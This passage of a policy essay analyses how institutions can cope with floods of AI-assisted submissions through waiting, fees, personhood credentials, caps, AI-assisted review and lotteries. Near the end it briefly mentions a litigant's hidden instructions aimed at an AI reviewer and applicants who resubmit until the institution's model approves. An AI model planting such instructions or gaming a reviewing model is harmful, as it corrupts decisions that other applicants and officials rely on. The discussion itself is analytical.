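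Naito uses waiting to show that a step can meet all four. The submitter goes to an office, proves his identity at the start and end of a wait, and receives a code that admits one submission. The base wait might be two hours, and it grows with the submission's score for length and complexity. The submitter goes ahead if

π > c + w × T × k + κ

where π is what the submission is expected to bring in, c is the cost of preparing it, w is the hourly cost of the person who waits, T is the base wait, k is the multiplier for complexity and κ is the cost of arranging each wait. Naito's example has a submission worth 10,000, a wage of 30 an hour and a multiplier of two. Leaving out the small costs, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it. Waiting therefore works against cheap filings in bulk and hardly at all against valuable ones.

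Naito allows submitters to hire others to wait, arguing that each stand-in spends his own time and that the number of people willing to do so limits the volume. But that limit is very high. At two hours each, 100,000 submissions need 200,000 hours, a year's work for about 100 people. At $30 an hour that would cost $6 million, so a rich sender is limited by money, just as with a fee. A two-hour wait does let a poor person who has time submit without paying, but a $60 fee with a good waiver could do much the same without wasting anyone's time.

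The office that checks identities can also become a bottleneck, as Naito notes, and crowding at Social Security offices has put many people off. Naito would exempt urgent legal proceedings from waiting, but the applications flooding the German social courts are urgent ones.

Naito doesn't recommend waiting in its current form, because it burdens disabled people and those in remote regions, and would replace it with anything that meets the requirements with less social burden. One alternative is an online version, in which submitters prove their identity at the start and end of a timed session. This is easier for people who can't travel, but it is also easier to delegate and depends on the online identity checks that AI is weakening.

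### Checking a person once

Proving in person that they exist would be much less of a burden for people if they had to do it only once. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which digitally show a website that the holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. The idea relies on the fact that AI can't pass for a human offline or break modern cryptography.

An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential from it. It relies on evidence from the physical world, such as a visit or a passport. The holder can then use the credential on many websites. Each site receives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each site knows the holder only by a pseudonym used nowhere else, so sites can't link one person's accounts even if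 they cooperate with the issuer.

This makes submission caps and bans much easier to enforce. *Clarkesworld* could keep out a banned sender without learning his name, and the student who flooded the FCC with comments under invented names could have sent only a few. But a credential doesn't show who wrote a submission, and Adler and colleagues want holders to be able to authorise AI agents to act for them. If many people each filed once, they would all pass the check. A court also can't fine a pseudonym, so signed liability still requires a legal name.

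Existing identity schemes make different trade-offs. Estonia's identity card lets citizens sign contracts online, which is useful for liability but reveals who is signing. World ID uses a biometric check to give each person a single credential. The European Union is preparing digital identity wallets. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes that a person vouch for every program that connects to a website, cites a May 2025 regulation on registering the services that will rely on these wallets. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes that proof-of-personhood schemes are not yet widespread and that some require people to attend an event. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity into the services most exposed to flooding before they need it.

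### Where credentials can fail

People can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open any number of accounts, where people prove their personhood and then hand the accounts to programs. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that such schemes limit volume only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential and no program can generate one. Limits on use reduce the damage. If someone sold the use of a credential for $13 a month, the median price of the account-fraud tasks on RentAHuman, and a site allowed two submissions a month, each would cost the buyer $6.50. That price would stop junk comments but not fraudulent claims for benefits. A bought credential is also less useful if it expires or if the holder has to renew it with the original document.

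The issuer can also make mistakes or act dishonestly, for example by giving one person two credentials, refusing someone who qualifies, or creating false credentials for its own benefit. An issuer that accepts a passport over the internet has the same weakness as other online document checks. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that none has too much power, but one person could then hold a credential from each. With five issuers, a cap of two papers a month would become ten unless the site accepted only one issuer.

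The cryptography protects privacy only when people use the credential. It doesn't stop websites from tracking visitors in other ways, and a dishonest site could claim a credential needs renewing and ask for a picture of the holder's passport. People may also speak less freely if they believe the government can trace them, even when it can't. Some governments might prefer a system that does trace them. In 2024 Chinese authorities proposed one that would link online activity to legal identities.

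Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. People who have a credential can lose access to it by losing a phone. Easy replacement helps them, but the issuer has to cancel the old credential each time, or a bulk sender could collect several by falsely reporting losses.

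## Restricting submissions or expanding review

An institution can keep submission easy and review more by hiring staff, simplifying its process or giving part of the work to AI. In the 84 suspected cases of flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools more often than they added friction.

### What governments did in 84 cases

The researchers looked at the same 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations, in 12 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States. An AI model with web search named 2,288 services that might have a problem. A service counted as a case only if AI could plausibly make it easier to use, demand had visibly changed, and an official or a credible outside source had said that AI was involved. AI models gathered and criticised the evidence, and a person reviewed every case before keeping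 or dropping it. Fewer than one service in 20 passed, mostly because nobody had publicly linked a change in demand to AI.

In 58 of the 84 cases, officials said AI was involved. In 87%, people used a chatbot to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 34 cases, requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous, and a fee or cap per submission does little about those.

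The collection can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures over several years, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Officials are also more likely to notice AI in a long letter than in a form with short boxes, which may be why almost every case involves text.

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 14 | Japan blocked some internet addresses during a consultation | Shuts out some honest people |
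| Redesign | 13 | South Korea introduced a service that verifies court case numbers | Large changes take years |
| AI tools | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates | Law often limits automated decisions |

Most of these responses were small. The redesigns were minor, and nearly all the AI tools handled one step of a longer process. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on services as moderate so far.

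Schmitz and colleagues argue that friction is the quickest response and will usually be enough. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, while a new digital system can take a decade, so friction may be the only response an unprepared government can make in time. But friction deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and it can cancel the improvement in access that AI brought. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check in advance which services are exposed and which responses the law allows. They consider the services most at risk to be those that pay well and used to be hard to apply to, such as tax refunds and court claims.

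Their evidence that friction works comes from earlier surges in demand, because they didn't measure the results in the 84 cases. The British tribunal fees support their argument on volume. Australia's plan to charge for information requests, which they list among the responses to flooding, is much weaker evidence.

### Australia's fee for information requests

Australians can request documents from federal agencies under a 1982 freedom of information law, and applying has been free since 2010. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to bring back application fees. The health minister, Mark Butler, said the government was being inundated with anonymous requests and that AI bots were suspected of generating many of them.

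According to a digest of the bill by the Parliament of Australia, the attorney-general then explained that eSafety, the online safety regulator, had received nearly 600 requests in a short time from an automated generator. This was a web form that the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, had launched in 2024 to help people ask eSafety for documents about their own name or social media account. The known part of this flood therefore came from a campaign with a web form, not from AI acting alone. An Australian Senate committee report adds that eSafety's requests had risen by 2,288% in a year and that many belonged to a campaign meant to divert its staff. Nobody could say how many requests AI had helped to write, because agencies don't have to record this.

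The fee would have been close to those of the Australian states, which charge 30 to 58 Australian dollars. People asking for their own personal information would have paid nothing, and others could have sought a waiver for financial hardship. About 74% of the 43,456 requests in 2024–25 were for personal information, so only about 11,300 would have required a fee. At $50 each, they would have raised at most $565,000. Agencies spent almost $100 million on processing that year, or about $2,300 per request, so deterring about 250 requests would have saved as much as the fees could have raised.

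The exemption would probably have covered the 600 requests to eSafety too, since the people using the form were asking about themselves. The bill's requirement for proof of identity in such requests would have affected them more.

Supporters of the bill could point out that requests had risen by 25% in a year and that public servants spent more than a million hours on them, about 25 hours for each request they completed. Queensland's information commissioner told the committee that the state's own fee had been effective in avoiding the risks of anonymous applications. On the other side, the Australia Institute, a think tank, noted that public servants had handled many more requests 20 years earlier. The Australian Lawyers Alliance argued that foreign governments and large companies would pay $50 without hesitation. A small newsroom that makes 100 requests a year would have to pay $5,000.

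The bill also let agencies refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours to process. Unlike a flat fee, this limit would have dealt with complex requests, but an agency with disorganised records would reach it sooner and could refuse more requests.

The lower house passed the bill on 6 November 2025 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025), but the government withdrew it on 5 March 2026 because the Senate would not support it. In the debate, Senator Katy Gallagher promised to return with new reforms, and Senator David Shoebridge said that the government had produced no evidence of bots (Senate Hansard, 2026). Schmitz and colleagues at one point treat the fees as reintroduced and apparently effective, but nobody ever paid one. In October 2026, the regulator for privacy and information access reported that demand was still growing (OAIC, 2026).

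Several witnesses suggested letting people see their own records without a formal request. This could remove up to three quarters of requests from the system. It would save a smaller share of the work, because someone would still have to check the pages before releasing them, and the average request to the Department of Home Affairs involves 175 pages.

### The Dutch property-tax reform

Dutch municipalities value homes for tax, and owners can object to the valuation. Intermediary companies flooded municipalities with objections filed on owners' behalf, and Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among their more serious cases. The Netherlands responded with a reform that stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request but still let homeowners object.

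If an intermediary earned 200 euros for each successful objection and won 20% of them, each objection would be worth 40 euros on average. If software drafted each one for two euros, the company would have a reason to object for every home it could sign up. Without the 200-euro payment, the company would have no reason to file, while a homeowner who could save 60 euros in tax would have as much reason to object as before.

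The reform thus separates bulk senders from ordinary people better than a fee does, since it places no burden on owners who file alone. It does burden owners who objected only because a company did the work for them. Many of them could now ask a chatbot instead, and if they do, a mass of single filers will replace the intermediaries. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether the number of objections fell. The reform would not help the German social courts, where most new applicants seem to be acting for themselves.

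### Naito's case for limiting intake

Naito argues that expanding review can't solve the problem on its own if submissions keep multiplying. His starting point is that proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the review capacity. An office with 12,000 hours a year can examine 3,000 submissions at four hours each. If 6,000 arrive, it must leave half of them unread or give each one two hours.

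The load, V × L, grows faster than either part. If the number of submissions rises by 20% a year and the time each one needs rises by about 8%, the load rises by 30%, because 1.20 × 1.083 = 1.30. After t years it is 1.3^t times its original size. Doubling review capacity therefore buys as much time as the load takes to double:

1.3^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262 ≈ 2.6 years

Cutting the load works the same way. Suppose an added step permanently removes 95% of it. One twentieth is left, and that has to grow twentyfold before the office is back where it started:

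1.3^t = 20, so t = ln 20 / ln 1.3 = 2.996 / 0.262 ≈ 11.4 years

Slowing the load's growth has a more lasting effect. If it grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the doubled capacity would last 5.0 years instead of 2.6. Naito therefore prefers a submission cap per person to hiring or to a deterrent that works only once, because V stops growing once people reach the cap.

Growth of 30% a year is realistic in the short run. Self-represented cases in US federal courts rose by 32% in fiscal 2025, and arXiv's submissions grew by about 40% a year between September 2024 and September 2026. However, 30% growth for 11 years would mean about 18 times as many hours of work. Papers might multiply like that, since an AI system can keep producing them, but only a limited number of people have a benefits dispute or a tax valuation to contest. Naito's argument is therefore stronger for journals and patent offices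 than for services where each person has only a few possible claims.

### The simulation and its assumptions

Naito also used a simulation to compare an institution that only expands review with one that also limits submissions per person and makes submissions harder to send if they score high on his measure of length and complexity. He drew 100,000 combinations of inputs at random from ranges he had chosen.

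| Input | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Share of review capacity in use at the start | 10–50% |
| Yearly growth in the number of submissions | 10–27% |
| Yearly growth in the time each submission needs | 10–40% |
| Capacity added each year when the institution only expands review | 10–20% of the starting level |
| Capacity added each year when it also limits intake | 2–8% of the starting level |
| Share of the load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
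| Time until that effect has faded completely | 5–50 years |
| Highest volume that the submission limit allows | Twice the starting volume |

The institution that only expanded review ran out of capacity after a median of five years, compared with eight for the one that also limited intake. Adding the limit did better in 91% of the combinations, with a median gain of three years.

Most of this depends on how long the score keeps working. If its effect fades within about six years, limiting intake is the better choice in fewer than half of the combinations, however strong the effect was at first. With an initial cut of 50% that disappears over five years, the median gain is zero, and limiting intake is worse more often than it is better. Naito fears that the effect could fade even faster. A submission limit alone never does worse than expanding review alone, provided it takes no resources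 away from review, and in fast-growing fields it adds a median of three years.

The inputs are guesses, and some of them strongly affect the results. Every simulated institution starts with at least half its capacity free, but most institutions that complain of flooding are already full. Naito also assumes that limits on intake slow the growth of capacity because they use up money and staff. Without that assumption, the median gain rises to five years. If the time per submission didn't grow, a submission limit would keep the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

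Even the better institution eventually falls far behind. In the median run, half of demand exceeds its review capacity after ten years, compared with 82% for an institution that only expands review. After 20 years, the share is above 90% for both. Naito describes his design as a way to buy time.

### When AI adds review capacity

The simulation assumes that better tools and new staff add roughly the same amount of capacity every year. That is reasonable for hiring, but AI could raise capacity by a percentage each year, just as it raises the load. Naito works out this case as well. If capacity starts at twice the load and grows by 20% a year while the load grows by 30%, it lasts

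t = ln 2 / (ln 1.3 − ln 1.2) = 0.693 / 0.080 ≈ 8.7 years

instead of 2.6. If capacity grows as fast as the load, it never runs out. Naito doubts this can happen, because the number of trained reviewers would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. But the number of reviewers needn't grow if each one gets through more submissions every year.

How far AI can expand review depends on the time a person must still spend on each file. Suppose an official needs four hours to process a benefits claim, and AI takes over the reading, the search for relevant rules and the draft reply. If the official still has to spend 30 minutes checking and deciding, each official can handle eight times as many claims. If claims grow by 30% a year, the same number of officials can keep up for 7.9 years. After that, AI can't increase capacity further unless officials spend less than 30 minutes on each claim. The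 dispute over whether to limit submissions or expand review therefore depends largely on how much human attention each decision needs.

Few published results show how much time AI saves reviewers. In the Philippine hiring experiment, recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI-led interviews. At US Social Security, the fraud check on phone claims delayed retirement claims. So a tool that takes over one step can slow the next.

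Some institutions that receive the extra work are approaching AI cautiously. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, estimates that claims have risen by about 70% in three years. According to Howell, it is considering an AI voice agent to sort calls to its helpline, and senior staff are trying to settle disputes informally before a hearing. Australia's information regulator said until October 2026 that it used no AI. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* reports that the regulator now uses it to summarise material and search documents, but not to make statutory decisions.

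Law is one reason for this caution. Many countries restrict automated decisions by public bodies, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems. An Australian private member's bill from September 2026, which parliament has not passed, would go further. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises it as generally barring agencies from automating judgements that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Such rules protect applicants, but they also set the minimum time that a person must spend on each file.

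Expanding review with AI can also increase the total number of errors. Naito gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while AI screening halves its error rate. If it once received 1,000 applications and wrongly approved 2%, it made 20 harmful approvals. With 3,000 applications and a 1% rate, it makes 30. This is a serious objection for drug approvals or patents, where the total number of mistakes matters. A benefits office, though, must also count the people who would otherwise have waited months for money they were owed.

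Human reviewers make mistakes too. In June 2025 an appeals court in Georgia threw out a trial judge's order that relied on nonexistent cases. A program that looks up each citation could have caught this. Such checks can scale with the number of filings because they have a definite answer, and they leave the judge more time for questions that don't.

People can also manipulate a reviewing system. Paper filing can stop hidden instructions like the Connecticut litigant's. An applicant who can use the same AI model as the institution is a harder problem, because he can revise a submission until the model approves it and then send it. Keeping the institution's system secret would make this more difficult, but people whose claims fail are often entitled to know why.

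Someone must also be accountable for each decision. An official who signs 200 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That is rarely enough time to find a mistake, but the official can still be blamed for one. Naito cites research that calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, describe the result on Schneier on Security as a series of arms races. Applicants use AI to write, employers use it to sort applications, and the same happens in courts, journals and social media. They expect "the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy", but think institutions may still have to adopt it because nobody can withdraw tools that run on a laptop. They welcome the writing help these tools give people who could never pay for it,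 but want institutions to prevent fraud, such as a lobbyist passing off hundreds of generated letters as the views of separate citizens.

Their essay gives examples but no measurements, so it can't show which side is gaining. It does explain why an institution shouldn't rely on detecting AI text. They argue that a magazine that wants only human writing will eventually have to accept work only from authors it trusts, which would end the open submissions that Clarke has worked to keep.

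### Rewards, deposits, forms and lotteries

Institutions have other options besides friction and faster review. The table applies four of them to the earlier example of a 500-euro payment, where each application was worth 0.50 euros to the bulk sender and 100 euros to the honest applicant. It assumes that sending an application costs almost nothing, and that reviewers flag 90% of the bulk sender's applications as abusive and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones.

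| Option | Value to the bulk sender | Value to the honest applicant | Effect on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the payment | 0.25 euros | 50 euros | Little change |
| Take a 20-euro deposit and keep it if the application is abusive | –17.50 euros | 99.80 euros | Fewer applications, but somebody must decide what is abusive |
| Replace free text with a structured form | 0.50 euros | 100 euros | Less reading for each application |
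| Examine a random half of the applications | 0.25 euros | 50 euros | Half as many applications to read |

Halving the payment costs the honest applicant 50 euros but doesn't deter the bulk sender, who still gains from every application. Cutting rewards works better when an institution can remove them only for bulk senders, as the Dutch reform did, or can do without them, as curl did when it stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Schmitz and colleagues note that lower rewards remain effective however good AI becomes, but usually require new legislation. Governments may also cut payments for budgetary reasons. Britain's benefits department plans its budget on past take-up, so a chatbot that helped everyone claim what they were entitled to could use up the money and create pressure for smaller payments.

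The deposit does best in the table, even if reviewers aren't very good at spotting abuse. The bulk sender loses money once they catch more than one application in 40, the rate at which he forfeits an average of 0.50 euros per application (20 euros × 2.5%). He would also have to put up 200,000 euros in advance for 10,000 applications. However, the deposit burdens honest applicants who can't spare 20 euros until the decision arrives, and the 1% who lose their money by mistake. Naito rejects both deposits and fees because they burden people with few resources.

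Howell's refundable charge on AI-generated court filings would also be hard to apply, because courts can't reliably tell who used AI. The Fair Work Commission has drafted guidance that asks people to disclose their use of AI. If disclosure triggered a charge, only people who were honest about using AI would pay it.

A structured form reduces the time reviewers spend on each submission and takes honest people little effort. It can require the date of the decision, the amount in dispute and one reason in 200 words, instead of the 20 pages a chatbot might produce. It doesn't reduce the number of submissions, since AI can easily complete a form, and some complicated cases won't fit. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest that governments pay some benefits without an application, using data they already hold. That would remove the flood of forms for those benefits, but it depends on agencies sharing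 accurate records, and many governments have taken decades to build such systems.

Naito mentions lotteries as a last resort, for when the friction needed to match submissions to capacity would be unreasonable. An institution would record each submission's legal date, so that nobody missed a deadline by being unlucky, and then randomly select as many as it had time to examine. A lottery favours nobody for having money, free time or contacts, and the submissions it selects get a full review.

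But a lottery rewards bulk senders unless it limits entries. If 100 honest applicants and one sender with 10,000 submissions enter a draw for 1,000 reviews, about ten of the honest applicants will get one. If each verified person gets one entry, all 100 will. Even a fair draw is hard to justify for a court or a benefits office, which owes everyone an answer. A lottery makes more sense for research grants or magazine submissions, where most applicants expect to be turned down and can try again elsewhere.
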